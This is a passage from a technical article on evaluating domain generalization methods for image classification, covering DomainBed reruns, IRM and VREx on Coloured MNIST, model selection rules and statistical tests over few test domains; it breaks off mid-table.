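RSC's lower score may not be due to a different implementation, because its official code also fell short of the published result. *Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021), a thesis by the contributor of DomainBed's RSC code, reports five runs of the official code on each PACS test domain with ResNet-18. The runs averaged 83.1%. Choosing the best run in each domain with hindsight would raise the average only to 84.2%.

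The thesis also describes a problem in the published method. RSC uses gradients to choose which image regions to mute, but a ResNet averages over all regions immediately after the layer where RSC makes this choice, so the gradient is the same for every region and cannot single one out. The official code avoids the problem by taking gradients from an earlier layer. The paper does not mention this, so an implementation based on the paper alone would differ from the official code.

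Huang and colleagues warn on their code page that reproducing their results requires the same software, hardware and random seed, and that RSC needs retuning on a different set-up. They later changed the method to reduce these fluctuations. The page also offers four trained ResNet-18 models, one per test domain, with an average accuracy of 86.4%. RSC can evidently produce networks this accurate, but a score that depends on the seed and graphics card is a poor guide to what another user will get.

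RSC may still have some advantage with the smaller network, ResNet-18. The thesis's 83.1% is 3.2 points above Huang and colleagues' own baseline (79.9%) and 3.5 points above the better of DomainBed's two ERM results with that network. However, this is not a fair test, because the official settings came from the comparisons on PACS test domains described earlier. DomainBed has no RSC results with ResNet-18, since its RSC runs used only ResNet-50.

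### A larger network adds more than any method

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also trained ERM with and without augmentation on two sizes of network. These are the accuracies under training-domain validation, in per cent:

| Network and data | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | TerraIncognita | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, no augmentation | 75.8 | 79.6 | 61.0 | 35.0 | 35.8 |
| ResNet-18, augmentation | 75.8 | 79.1 | 60.0 | 40.0 | 35.3 |
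| ResNet-50, no augmentation | 78.6 | 83.2 | 67.7 | 41.5 | 41.4 |
| ResNet-50, augmentation | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 |

The reported gains, averaged over seven datasets, are 3.7 points from the larger network and 0.5 from augmentation. Those averages include two MNIST datasets, where neither change applies. On the five datasets in the table, the larger network adds about 5.2 points, roughly four times CORAL's lead on the same five. Augmentation adds about 0.7 points on average there, but it raises accuracy on TerraIncognita by almost five points and lowers it on OfficeHome by about one.

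Network size therefore matters a great deal when a paper copies its baseline from elsewhere. With augmentation, ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 by 6.4 points on PACS. A new method that did nothing useful would show the same gain if it were tested on ResNet-50 against a ResNet-18 baseline, and that gain would be larger than the one RSC claimed.

The same effect makes ERM look too strong in the comparison with published scores. DDAIG, a method that generates extra training images, had reported 83.1% on PACS with ResNet-18. ERM in DomainBed beats that score by 2.4 points with ResNet-50 but falls 4.0 points short of it with ResNet-18. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz acknowledge that their larger network is one reason ERM does well against earlier results.

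*Randomized Adversarial Style Perturbations for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that DDAIG uses separate hyperparameters for each target domain, and calls comparisons with it unfair for that reason. Using separate settings is legitimate, as in DomainBed, if they are chosen without the test domain's labels and every method may do the same.

The rerun methods all used the same network, so network size cannot explain why they performed about equally. It does explain why a modern ERM scores higher than many older published results, and it suggests where larger improvements might come from. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz suspect that, among models pretrained on ImageNet, performance on new domains depends mainly on the original model's ImageNet accuracy, though two ResNets are too few to establish this.

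### How a tuned method turns into ERM

Most of the rival methods can behave like ERM at some hyperparameter setting, so equal performance is hard to interpret. A method may match ERM only because the hyperparameter search chose such a setting.

Training-domain validation encourages this. When a method minimises $R(f) + \lambda P(f)$, a larger $\lambda$ lowers the penalty $P$ but raises the training loss $R$. The validation images come from the same domains as the training images, so accuracy on them mostly reflects $R$, and a lower $P$ does not in itself improve it. Unless the penalty also happens to reduce overfitting, selecting on this accuracy will tend to yield a small $\lambda$.

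In the earlier VREx example, a strong penalty favours the model with equal losses over one with a lower average loss. If the validation losses are similar to the training losses, selecting by average performance on the same two domains favours the other model. Tuning VREx this way therefore counteracts the penalty and is likely to produce a model close to ERM.

RSC can also become nearly identical to ERM. It mutes a share of the features in a share of each batch. DomainBed draws both shares uniformly between 0 and 0.5, and if either is close to zero, RSC does almost nothing. In a search of 20 draws, about four would have at least one share below 0.05. The selection rule can then choose a nearly inactive RSC whenever muting hurts accuracy on the training domains. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz did not tabulate the winning settings, so their results don't show how often this happened.

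On DomainNet, IRM and VREx scored about seven points below ERM, which is evidence that a method's hyperparameter search does not always include a setting equivalent to well-tuned ERM. If each search had included one, training-domain validation should have found it. The penalty weights in these searches never reach zero, and the few draws with a mild penalty also need a suitable learning rate and batch size. Both methods' scores varied widely between the three repetitions, as one would expect if only some searches contained a good setting with a mild penalty.

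Group DRO's deficit on DomainNet is just as large, but it hardly varied between repetitions, so bad luck in the hyperparameter search is an unlikely cause. Its weighting may suit DomainNet badly, because the dataset includes very hard domains, such as quick drawings and infographics, which would receive much of the weight.

Mixup does not fit this pattern either. If the published range for its mixing setting is correct, none of its 20 draws makes it behave almost like ERM. Its results are consistent with this, since a method that had turned into ERM would not gain 1.6 points on one dataset and lose 1.7 on another.

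Equal tuning can therefore bring a method level with the baseline in at least three ways. The search can weaken a penalty until it has no effect, as may have happened with RSC. The method's original advantage may have depended on a weaker baseline or on favourable runs. Or the method can change the model substantially but gain on some datasets what it loses on others, as mixup did, and only this case clearly shows what the method itself does.

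### How far the negative result reaches

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz caution that nobody can rigorously prove a broad claim such as "this method does not outperform ERM", because the method could always win with another dataset, network or search range. A claim that others can check has to specify the experimental setting, and the two leave readers to judge whether their own setting is relevant.

They also say that their results do not refute the earlier papers, since stronger implementations of some methods might still improve on ERM. In their study, one implementation of RSC, tuned with 20 draws per search and selected without test labels, reached 85.2%, while ERM reached 85.5%. This does not show that the published 87.8% for RSC was false.

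Some features of the setup probably favour ERM. Methods with many settings get few draws, the search ranges rarely produce mild penalties, and the selection rule does not reward invariance. Oracle selection removes the last of these. It raised VREx's average by 2.6 points and ERM's by 2.1, but VREx remained half a point behind ERM. On Coloured MNIST alone, oracle selection put IRM and VREx more than nine points ahead of ERM.

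## Why do invariance penalties win on Coloured MNIST only with test-domain selection?

In Coloured MNIST, colour is a shortcut that improves predictions in two domains and worsens them in the third. IRM and VREx can make a network rely less on colour, but this lowers its accuracy in the two domains where colour helps. If those are the training domains, selecting models by their accuracy on them rejects the models that would do best on the third. The penalties' advantage therefore appears only when the researcher selects models using test-domain labels.

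### What colour and shape are worth

Arjovsky and colleagues gave each digit a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for 5 to 9. They then flipped each label with 25% probability, so the digit's shape predicts the final label 75% of the time. They coloured each digit red or green to match its final label, except for 10% of digits in the first domain, 20% in the second and 90% in the third, which got the other colour. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call these domains +90%, +80% and −90%.

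Three idealised predictors would get these accuracies, in per cent:

| Predictor | +90% | +80% | −90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour reader (red means 1, green means 0) | 90 | 80 | 10 |
| Shape reader | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| Guesser | 50 | 50 | 50 |

When +90% and +80% are the training domains, colour predicts the label correctly 85% of the time in the pooled data, and shape does so 75% of the time. When the two disagree, colour is more likely to be right, so a network can minimise its average error by using colour alone.

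When −90% is one of the training domains, the colour shortcut mostly cancels out. Colour agrees with the label 45% of the time when +80% and −90% are pooled, and exactly 50% of the time when +90% and −90% are. Shape then predicts the label best, and plain ERM learns to use it. In DomainBed, under training-domain validation, ERM scored 71.7% on +90% and 72.9% on +80%, close to the ceiling of 75%. The problem that IRM is meant to solve arises only when −90% is the test domain.

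### The results under three rules

These are DomainBed's accuracies with −90% as the test domain, in per cent, with standard errors where they exceed 0.3:

| Selection rule | ERM | IRM | VREx | IRM's lead in the three-domain average (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 10.0 | 10.2 | 10.2 | 0.5 |
| Leave-one-domain-out validation | 10.0 | 23.1 ± 10.7 | 10.1 | 3.6 |
| Test-domain selection (oracle) | 28.7 ± 0.5 | 58.5 ± 3.3 | 55.2 ± 4.0 | 9.9 |

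With oracle selection, IRM's lead over ERM comes entirely from the −90% domain, where it is 29.8 points ahead. That adds 9.9 points to its average over the three domains. On the other two domains, IRM is within half a point of ERM. VREx's average is 9.2 points above ERM's with oracle selection, but only 0.3 and 0.2 points above it under the two fair rules.

ARM made the largest gain under fair selection, averaging 56.2% with training-domain validation against 51.5% for ERM. Most of this gain comes from the +90% domain, where ARM scored 82.0%, more than any classifier could score from shape alone. ARM gives the classifier a summary of the domain, so the classifier can probably detect whether colours and shapes tend to agree and use colour when they do. On −90% ARM scored 10.2%, similar to the other methods. The best method under fair selection thus seems to have gained by making better use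 of colour, which an invariance penalty is meant to discourage.

### Validation images that contain the shortcut

When −90% is the test domain, training-domain validation uses images from the +90% and +80% domains. On these images, a classifier that uses only colour scores 85%, and one that uses only shape scores 75%. The shape classifier is the ideal solution, but it ranks ten points below the colour shortcut. A penalty that succeeds in making the model ignore colour therefore lowers validation accuracy, just as it would if it had damaged the model.

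The original IRM results show the same conflict. Arjovsky and colleagues report that ERM reached 87.4% accuracy in the training domains and 17.1% in the test domain, while IRM reached 70.8% and 66.9%. Anyone choosing between the two models by training-domain accuracy would have picked ERM, which led by almost 17 points.

Selecting by the worst training domain instead of the average would not help, since a model that predicts from colour scores at least 80% in both training domains. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation*, Krueger and colleagues trained networks on Coloured MNIST with different values of $\beta$, the strength of the VREx penalty. Stronger penalties made the losses more even across domains, as the networks came to rely on shape instead of colour. But the lowest worst-case loss in the two training domains came at $\beta = 100$. Krueger and colleagues use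 this example to argue that raising the training losses can be necessary for good results in other domains.

Selecting models by the training objective also works badly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* compares 100 random settings for IRM on this task. The network with the lowest IRM objective, at one fixed penalty weight, had a clearly higher test loss than a predictor that always outputs zero.

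### Holding out a training domain fails in two ways

Leave-one-domain-out validation tests each setting on a domain the network has not seen, so it might expose the shortcut. The next table gives the validation scores that idealised predictors would get. The colour reader is a network that uses colour in whichever direction gives the highest accuracy on its own training data.

| Test domain | Validation rule | Colour reader (%) | Shape reader (%) | Guesser (%) |
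|---|---|---|---|---|
| −90% | training-domain | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| −90% | leave-one-domain-out | 85 | 75 | 50 |
| +90% | training-domain | 55 | 75 | 50 |
| +90% | leave-one-domain-out | 15 | 75 | 50 |
| +80% | training-domain | 50 | 75 | 50 |
| +80% | leave-one-domain-out | 10 | 75 | 50 |

When −90% is the test domain, one inner run trains on +90% and is scored on +80%, and the other does the reverse. Colour predicts the label in the same direction in both domains, so a model that uses only colour again averages 85%.

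The VREx penalty is always zero in these inner runs because each has only one training domain. IRM's penalty can still be positive, but it only measures whether the outputs are well scaled for that domain, and a model that predicts from colour can satisfy it.

IRM's score of 23.1% under this rule probably reflects luck. With three repetitions, that mean and its standard error of 10.7 are consistent with two searches that ended at 10% to 15% accuracy and one that ended at 44% to 49%, which would still be no better than guessing.

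The rule fails differently when −90% is one of the training domains. Suppose the test domain is +90%. One inner run trains on +80%, where colour is right 80% of the time and shape 75%, and is scored on −90%, where colour is right 10% of the time. The other trains on −90%, where reading colour in reverse is right 90% of the time, and scores 20% on +80%. A model that used shape would score much higher, but ERM doesn't learn to use shape in either run because colour is more accurate on the training domain. The best-scoring model that ERM produces is therefore one that has learnt nothing, which scores 50%.

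This would explain ERM's results of 50.0% on +90% and 50.1% on +80%, more than 20 points below its scores under training-domain validation. The explanation is an inference, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz do not list the selected settings. The pattern extends beyond ERM, since ten of the fourteen methods scored within one point of 50% on +90%.

### How researchers tuned IRM and VREx

Arjovsky and colleagues kept the IRM network with the highest minimum accuracy over the training and test domains. A network that relies on colour scores 10% on that criterion, one that guesses scores 50%, and one that relies on shape scores 75%, so the criterion directly favoured networks that use shape. *Fishr* (2021), which proposes another invariance penalty, lists the settings selected from the search's 50 random trials: a penalty weight of about 91,257, applied after 190 warm-up steps, and a learning rate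 of about 0.00049.

DomainBed's search rarely tries anything similar. Only about three of its 20 draws have a penalty weight above 10,000. Those draws also need a suitable learning rate and warm-up length, and the warm-up can last anywhere from 1 to 10,000 steps. This may be one reason IRM reached only 58.5% in DomainBed, even with the oracle, compared with 66.9% in the original paper. The two studies also used different networks.

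Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz report that Krueger and colleagues suggested choosing the VREx settings that do best across all domains of a different dataset, which requires no labels from the test domain.

Later papers have mostly kept the advantage of the original IRM search, in more or less visible ways:

| Paper | How it sets the penalty on Coloured MNIST |
|---|---|
| *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (2020) | training-domain validation, from four weights between 10,000 and 100,000 |
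| *Rich Feature Construction for the Optimization-Generalization Dilemma* (2022) | a search over five weights between 1,000 and 100,000 for IRM and VREx |
| *Pareto Invariant Risk Minimization* (2022) | test-domain selection, from weights between 10 and 100,000 |
| *DivIL* (2025) | existing values for IRM, VREx and *Fishr*, left unchanged |
| *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) | search ranges chosen by looking at test-domain performance |

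*Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* formally uses a fair selection rule, but the weakest penalty on its list is 10,000, so the rule cannot select a model that resembles ERM. It also keeps the original network width, learning rate and 190-step warm-up. Knowledge of the test domain can shape the list of candidates even if the choice among them uses no test labels. DomainBed applied the same rule to a range that included weak penalties, and IRM scored 10.2%.

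*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) acknowledges that its ranges for all methods were chosen by "peeking at test-domain performance". It adds that previous work did the same and that this is quite difficult to avoid on Coloured MNIST.

### How much the penalty achieves

The penalty still seems to contribute to IRM's gain. In DomainBed, ERM also had 20 hyperparameter draws and test-domain selection, but it reached only 28.7% on the −90% domain. If tuning with test labels explained all of IRM's gain, it should have raised ERM's accuracy as much.

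Most of IRM's 29.8-point lead over ERM on −90% reflects ERM scoring below chance. An untrained network would score about 50%, which is already 21.3 points above ERM. IRM is 8.5 points above chance, with a standard error of 3.3, and VREx is 5.2 above, with a standard error of 4.0. MMD, which matches feature distributions, scored 50.6% with the oracle. A heavy penalty can produce a chance-level score by suppressing everything the network might use, because a constant output also satisfies the penalty.

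The original experiment is better evidence that IRM can make a network use shape. IRM averaged 66.9% accuracy over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 2.5 points, which is well above guessing. Arjovsky and colleagues also trained ERM on greyscale images, and it scored 73.0%. IRM therefore closed almost nine tenths of the gap between ordinary ERM and the greyscale model. The search for IRM's settings used the test domain, but no setting could have produced this score unless the penalised network had learnt something about shape. Kamath and colleagues' comparison with random settings for both methods, described earlier, also supports this conclusion.

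Invariance methods lack a way to find the right penalty strength. If the penalty is too weak, the network relies on colour, and if it is too strong, it can stop the network from using either shape or colour. Kamath and colleagues show this second problem with a small calculation. They take three training domains in which shape predicts the wrong label 25% of the time and colour does so 10%, 20% or 30% of the time. Exact IRM finds the predictor that uses shape. They then shift these percentages by half a percentage point or less, as random sampling might, and the only predictor that satisfies the constraints in all three domains is the one that always outputs zero. On a finite dataset, increasing the penalty further and further is therefore likely to push the network towards a constant output.

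A useful penalty lies between these extremes, but accuracy in the training domains can't be used to find it. In the idealised case, this accuracy falls as the penalty gets stronger, from 85% for a model that relies on colour to 75% for one that relies on shape and 50% for one that always makes the same prediction. Selecting the model with the highest training-domain accuracy therefore always favours a weak penalty.

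### When IRM fails in principle

In some cases, IRM would fail even with a perfect selection rule. Kamath and colleagues reduce Coloured MNIST to two signals, shape and colour, each equal to +1 or −1, like the label $Y$. Shape is wrong with probability $\alpha$ in every domain, and colour is wrong with probability $\beta_e$ in domain $e$. Suppose a predictor $f$ outputs $a$ times the shape signal when shape and colour agree, and $b$ times the shape signal when they disagree. If $f$ uses only shape, then $a = b$.

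With squared error, the practical version of IRM has zero penalty in domain $e$ when $\mathbb{E}[(f-Y)f]=0$, which works out as

$$(1-\alpha-\beta_e+2\alpha\beta_e)\,a^2 + (\alpha+\beta_e-2\alpha\beta_e)\,b^2 = (1-\alpha-\beta_e)\,a + (\beta_e-\alpha)\,b.$$

Both sides are linear in $\beta_e$, so a predictor that satisfies the equation for two different values of $\beta_e$ satisfies it for all of them, and a third training domain of the same kind rules out nothing more. Two solutions always exist, the constant predictor $a=b=0$ and the predictor that uses only shape, $a=b=1-2\alpha$. Solving the equations for $a \neq b$ gives two more, with $a+b = 1/(1-2\alpha)$, but only if $8\alpha(1-\alpha) \le 1$, meaning shape predicts the wrong label less than about 14.6% of the time. These two solutions use colour but still pass IRM's test in every domain.

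In Coloured MNIST, shape is wrong 25% of the time, so the extra solutions do not exist and the penalty can work as intended. Kamath and colleagues also try $\alpha = 0.1$, with colour wrong 20% and 25% of the time in the two training domains. These are the expected squared losses (halved, as in their paper) when colour reverses and is wrong 90% of the time:

| Predictor | Loss on the reversed domain |
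|---|---|
| Shape reader (exact IRM) | 0.18 |
| ERM | 0.28 |
| Practical IRM, with an unlimited penalty weight | 0.38 |
| Constant zero | 0.50 |

Here the penalty makes the model rely on colour more than an ERM model does, and this reliance grows with the penalty's weight. When Kamath and colleagues trained real networks on this version of the task, the penalty did less harm, and IRM and ERM had about the same test loss. Part of IRM's success on the original dataset therefore depends on how much label noise the dataset's designers happened to add.

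IRM can also go wrong when several predictors are invariant. In another example from the same paper, two predictors each use one signal, and both are invariant across all domains. The first has a loss of 0.47 in every domain, and the second has a loss of $0.47 + 0.09\,\theta_e$, where $\theta_e$ varies by domain. If $\theta_e$ is negative in every training domain, IRM picks the second predictor, which is worse wherever $\theta_e$ is positive.

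The positive guarantees require more training domains than the benchmarks have. For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues prove that IRM's invariance carries over to new domains if there are at least $d - r + d/r$ sufficiently varied training domains, where $d$ is the number of inputs and $r$ the rank of the learned representation. With 20 inputs and rank 10, this means 12 training domains, whereas Coloured MNIST has two. They call the theorem pessimistic and note that two domains were often enough in their experiments, but they have no such guarantee for non-linear networks. As Kamath and colleagues summarise, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021) constructed a case with barely overlapping domains in which a predictor nearly matches IRM in training and nearly minimises IRM's practical objective, but does no better than ERM far from the training domains.

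Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, prove that if features must have the same distribution within each class in every domain, adding domains can never increase the information that the best such features carry about the label. They also tested CORAL on a close relative of Coloured MNIST, in which digits vary in both colour and rotation, adding training domains while keeping the amount of data fixed. With the largest number of domains, raising the penalty weight from 1 to 500 lowered accuracy from 69.4% to 59.8%, so a strong penalty is not a safe default even on such similar data.

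A single reversed test domain is also a narrow check on invariance. A network that read colour backwards would score 90% on the −90% domain but fail on the other two. A network that used only shape would score lower on the −90% domain, at about 75%, but would keep that score however strongly colour was linked to the label. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* warns that a poor choice of test domains can give a false sense of invariance, and proposes testing on a more varied set.

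### Selecting for shape without test labels

The rule by Li and colleagues stops colour from helping to predict labels in the validation data. On Coloured MNIST, it ideally pairs digits that have the same colour but opposite labels. A model that relies on colour gets exactly one digit in each pair right and scores 50%, while a model that relies on shape still scores 75%. Validation now correctly ranks the shape model higher, using only images from the training domains.

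With this approach, Li and colleagues report 69.7% on −90% and an average of 71.2%, compared with 51.5% for ERM in DomainBed. They followed DomainBed's protocol and drew all settings at random. Their main result comes from ERM trained on batches that they balanced in the same way, so it doesn't support the invariance penalties. They also report that balancing substantially improves existing methods.

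The approach suits this dataset unusually well because, for a given label, the +90% and +80% domains differ only in colour, which the model should ignore. If a useful feature also differed between domains, the same procedure would balance it out too.

Another option is to collect one more domain. *Implementation of Invariant Risk Minimization*, an independent version of the code, found no principled way to decide when to stop training from the training domains alone, and suggests setting aside a separate validation domain. This would require at least four domains: two for training, one for validation and one for testing. On Coloured MNIST, a model that uses shape beats one that uses colour wherever colour agrees with the label less than 75% of the time. A validation domain with 60% agreement would therefore be enough to rank them correctly, even though it doesn't reverse the shortcut.

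Newer selection rules do not necessarily address this problem. The 2026 rule by Liu and colleagues first discards every checkpoint more than half a point below the best validation accuracy. If −90% were the test domain and one checkpoint classified by colour, a checkpoint that classified perfectly by shape would score ten points lower in validation and be discarded.

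## How large must a gain be to stand out with three to six domains?

With four test domains, a method usually has to beat ERM by two to three points on average for the gain to stand out from the variation between domains. Most leads in DomainBed are smaller. More computing power helps only partly, because it allows repeated training runs but doesn't add domains to the dataset.

### Seeds, searches and domains

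Chance affects a published score in three ways. The random seed sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, so the same settings produce a different network with each seed. The hyperparameter search tries a few random settings, and another few might have included a better one. The dataset contains only the few domains that its creators happened to collect.

Zaveri measured the effect of seeds alone by training with the same settings five times. The median standard deviation of test accuracy (averaged over classes) was 2.25 points on TerraIncognita and 1.17 on SVIRO. He compared his selection rule with training-domain validation on 14 test domains, and the better rule changed with the seed on 11 of them. In *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), the best specialised method led ERM by 2.0 points, with standard deviations between seeds of 1.3 and 1.6.

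Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that papers with error bars often repeat the training with new seeds but ignore random variation in the hyperparameter search. They consider this acceptable for comparing the best result of each method, but not for studying model selection. Their own error bars cover variation from both seeds and searches because they repeated the entire study three times.

These error bars can be very large. On TerraIncognita's camera L100, ERM scored 49.8% under training-domain validation, with a standard error of 4.4 points. With three repetitions, this implies a standard deviation of about 7.6 points between complete searches and a 95% interval of roughly ±19 points. Three repetitions also give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. If the scores are normally distributed, the true value could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

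Much of the noise at L100 seems to come from choosing among the trained models. With test-domain selection, the standard error falls from 4.4 to 0.9. Some of this fall occurs because the best of 20 scores varies less than a typical score, but that alone would only roughly halve the standard error. Accuracy on the other three cameras is apparently a poor guide to which network will do well on L100.

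*Semantic-aware Random Convolution and Source Matching for Domain Generalization* (2025), on medical image segmentation, computes its error bars as standard deviations over all the images in a test set and three repetitions, so they mostly show how much the images differ in difficulty. It compares methods using a separate test across 14 combinations of source and target data.

A claim about new domains needs an error bar that includes the variation between domains. Suppose a researcher compares two methods on $D$ test domains, runs $R$ complete searches per domain, and retrains each selected setting with $S$ seeds. If the three kinds of variation are independent, the variance of the average gain is

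$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{domain}}}{D} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{search}}}{DR} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{seed}}}{DRS}.$$

Suppose each of the three standard deviations is two points. With four domains, one search and one seed, the standard error of the average gain is 1.7 points. Ten seeds lower it to 1.4, and ten complete searches lower it to 1.1. No number of repetitions on the same four domains can bring it below 1.0. Twelve domains with one search and one seed each would reach 1.0 with 12 searches, compared with the 40 needed for ten searches on each of four domains.

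### Comparing two methods domain by domain

Some domains are much harder than others. On PACS, ERM scores 97.2% on photos and 79.3% on sketches, and the standard deviation across the four domains is about eight points. Comparing two methods' averages without matching their scores by domain could therefore detect only very large gains. A paired comparison subtracts ERM's score from the other method's score on each domain, which removes the difficulty that both methods face.

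Under training-domain validation, CORAL's accuracy minus ERM's on art, cartoons, photos and sketches is +3.6, −0.8, +0.3 and −0.5 points. The mean $\bar g$ is 0.65 and the standard deviation $s$ is 2.02. With $D = 4$ domains, the 95% interval is

$$\bar g \pm t_{D-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{D}} = 0.65 \pm 3.18 \times \frac{2.02}{2} = 0.65 \pm 3.2.$$

The factor 3.18 comes from the t-distribution with three degrees of freedom. With many domains it would be 1.96, but four domains give only a rough estimate of $s$, and the larger factor allows for this. The interval runs from a loss of 2.6 points to a gain of 3.9. The mean is positive only because of art, and without that domain CORAL would be a third of a point behind ERM.

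The same calculation for all five datasets of natural images and drawings gives:

| Dataset | CORAL minus ERM in each domain (points) | Mean | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS | +3.6, −0.8, +0.3, −0.5 | +0.65 | −2.6 to +3.9 |
| OfficeHome | +4.0, +2.0, +0.7, +1.8 | +2.13 | −0.06 to +4.3 |
| VLCS | +0.6, +1.8, 0.0, +2.9 | +1.33 | −0.7 to +3.4 |
| TerraIncognita | +1.8, +0.1, +0.1, +4.1 | +1.53 | −1.5 to +4.5 |
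| DomainNet | +1.1, +0.9, −0.1, +1.2, +0.2, +0.3 | +0.60 | +0.04 to +1.2 |

On OfficeHome, CORAL scores higher in every domain, with an average gain of about two points, but the interval just includes zero. The gain on DomainNet is much smaller, but its interval just excludes zero because DomainNet has six domains and the gain is steadier across them. Both intervals end so close to zero that rounding in the published scores could change whether they include it.

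CORAL's lead on OfficeHome looks far more secure if we ask only whether it would recur in another run on the same four domains. CORAL averages 68.7% and ERM 66.5%, each with a standard error of 0.3 over three repetitions, so the lead is about five times its standard error. This is hard to reconcile with Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's statement that a t-test found no significant improvement over ERM. They do not say which scores they tested, but the statement can only refer to the averages over all datasets, because single datasets contain clear differences.

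The datasets taken together provide the strongest evidence for CORAL, which beats ERM in 18 of the 22 domains in the table, ties in one and loses in three. If each dataset counts as one observation, the 95% interval for the mean lead is 0.5 to 2.0 points, or 0.1 to 1.6 with the two MNIST datasets included. A small advantage is therefore plausible, but these intervals do not account for CORAL being the best of thirteen methods.

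All these intervals are probably too narrow, because they treat the domains as independent. In leave-one-domain-out evaluation on PACS, any two of the four training sets share two of their three domains. Each domain is also used once for testing and three times for training, so if the sketches have some peculiarity that suits CORAL, it can affect all four results.

Suppose the gains in any two domains have a correlation of $\rho$. The usual formula then understates the variance of the mean by a factor of

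$$\frac{1 + (D-1)\rho}{1-\rho}.$$

For four domains and a correlation of $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is 2.7, and the PACS interval widens from ±3.2 to ±5.3 points. Nobody can reliably estimate $\rho$ from four numbers, so the true width is unknown.

The calculation also treats the domains as a random sample from a wider population. The four domains in PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches) were not chosen at random from all possible styles. Gupta and Sethi (2026), in *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature-Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization*, avoid this assumption by restricting their conclusions to the four datasets they tested.

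### The gain that each number of domains can reveal

How large a gain has to be depends on how much it varies from domain to domain. For CORAL, the standard deviation ranges from 0.5 points on DomainNet to 2.0 on PACS. The following table shows the smallest average gain whose 95% interval excludes zero:

| Test domains | Gain needed if $s$ = 1 point | Gain needed if $s$ = 2 points | Smallest p-value in a sign-flip test |
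|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 3.2 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 0.063 |
| 6 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 0.9 | below 0.001 |

These are minimum requirements. A method whose true average gain equalled the figure for four domains would pass the test only a little more than half the time.

The last column concerns the sign-flip test, which does not assume that gains are normally distributed. If a method makes no difference, each domain's gain could just as easily have had the opposite sign, so the test computes the mean gain under every combination of signs. The p-value is the share of combinations whose mean is at least as far from zero as the observed one. PACS, OfficeHome, VLCS and TerraIncognita each have four domains, which allow 16 combinations. Even if a method improves every domain, reversing all the signs gives a mean equally far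 from zero, so the p-value cannot fall below 2/16, or 0.125. No gain on one of these datasets alone, however large, can reach the usual 0.05 threshold in this test.

Gupta and Sethi ran into this limit when they tested a method that rescales a network's features during training by a learned number for each training domain. They ran six variants on four datasets, with four test domains per dataset and four seeds, which took 384 training runs. The full method scored below ERM on all four datasets, by 1.0, 0.8, 1.7 and 3.0 points. The t-interval for the mean drop of 1.61 points just excluded zero, but the sign-flip test gave p = 0.125, or 0.25 after correction for two main comparisons. They had chosen the sign-flip test as their primary test, so they did not claim a difference.

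Gupta and Sethi average over seeds first and treat the four test domains as the observations. Each dataset gives 16 differences between two methods, one for each combination of domain and seed. Treating these as independent would have given a far smaller p-value and lowered the gain needed to stand out from 1.6 standard deviations to about 0.5. But testing four networks on the same sketches gives little information about how the method would perform on cartoons. Zaveri likewise warns that his 14 test domains with five seeds each do not amount to 70 independent domains.

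Even 14 domains leave considerable uncertainty. Zaveri's selection rule beat training-domain validation by an average of 0.10 points, with a 95% interval of −0.69 to +0.96. That interval includes gains as large as many of those in dispute, as well as losses of more than half a point.

The shortage of domains also weakens claims that two methods perform equally well. CORAL's interval on PACS includes both zero and a three-point gain. To show parity, a researcher has to choose a margin within which a difference would not matter, then show that all the plausible differences lie inside it. Gupta and Sethi used a margin of one point. When they compared separate scaling numbers for each training domain with one shared number, the average difference was −0.13 points, with a 90% interval of −0.43 to +0.17. If the four datasets' differences are roughly normal, this supports practical equality for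 their average. They could not show equality between the full method and ERM, even though the sign-flip test found no significant difference.

### Taking the best of many noisy scores

Picking the highest of several noisy scores adds a further upward bias. For $k$ equally good candidates with independent, normally distributed scores, the highest will on average exceed the mean by

$$\sigma \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x\,k\,\varphi(x)\,\Phi(x)^{k-1}\,dx,$$

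where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores, and $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. This comes to about $1.5\sigma$ for 10 candidates, $1.9\sigma$ for 20 and $2.5\sigma$ for 100. With a standard deviation of two points, 20 candidates therefore produce a spurious gain of 3.7 points and 100 produce one of 5.0.

Averaging over test domains leaves the bias unchanged if researchers pick the best-scoring setting separately for each domain, because every score in the average is then too high by the same expected amount. Choosing one setting for all four domains by its average score produces a smaller bias. The average of four independent scores has half the standard deviation of one score, so the bias for 20 candidates falls from 3.7 points to 1.9.

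Under a fair selection rule, most of this luck inflates the validation score, which the paper does not report as its result. A network may score highest on the validation images by chance, but that does not raise its accuracy on the test domain. Zaveri cites Cawley and Talbot's 2010 work on overfitting in model selection for the risk of choosing such a network. An overlong search can therefore choose a poor model, but it does not by itself raise the reported test score.

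When many methods are compared, the top score can also be partly luck. Based on DomainBed's error bars, a typical method's average over the seven datasets has a standard error of about 0.2 points. If thirteen methods were equally good, the luckiest would score about 0.3 points above their common mean. CORAL's 0.9-point lead is larger than that, so luck in random seeds and hyperparameter searches probably does not explain all of it. This calculation does not account for luck in the choice of domains.

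Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz also ran a larger search for ERM on PACS, with 100 settings instead of 20:

| Selection rule | 20 settings (%) | 100 settings (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-domain validation | 85.5 | 85.2 | −0.3 |
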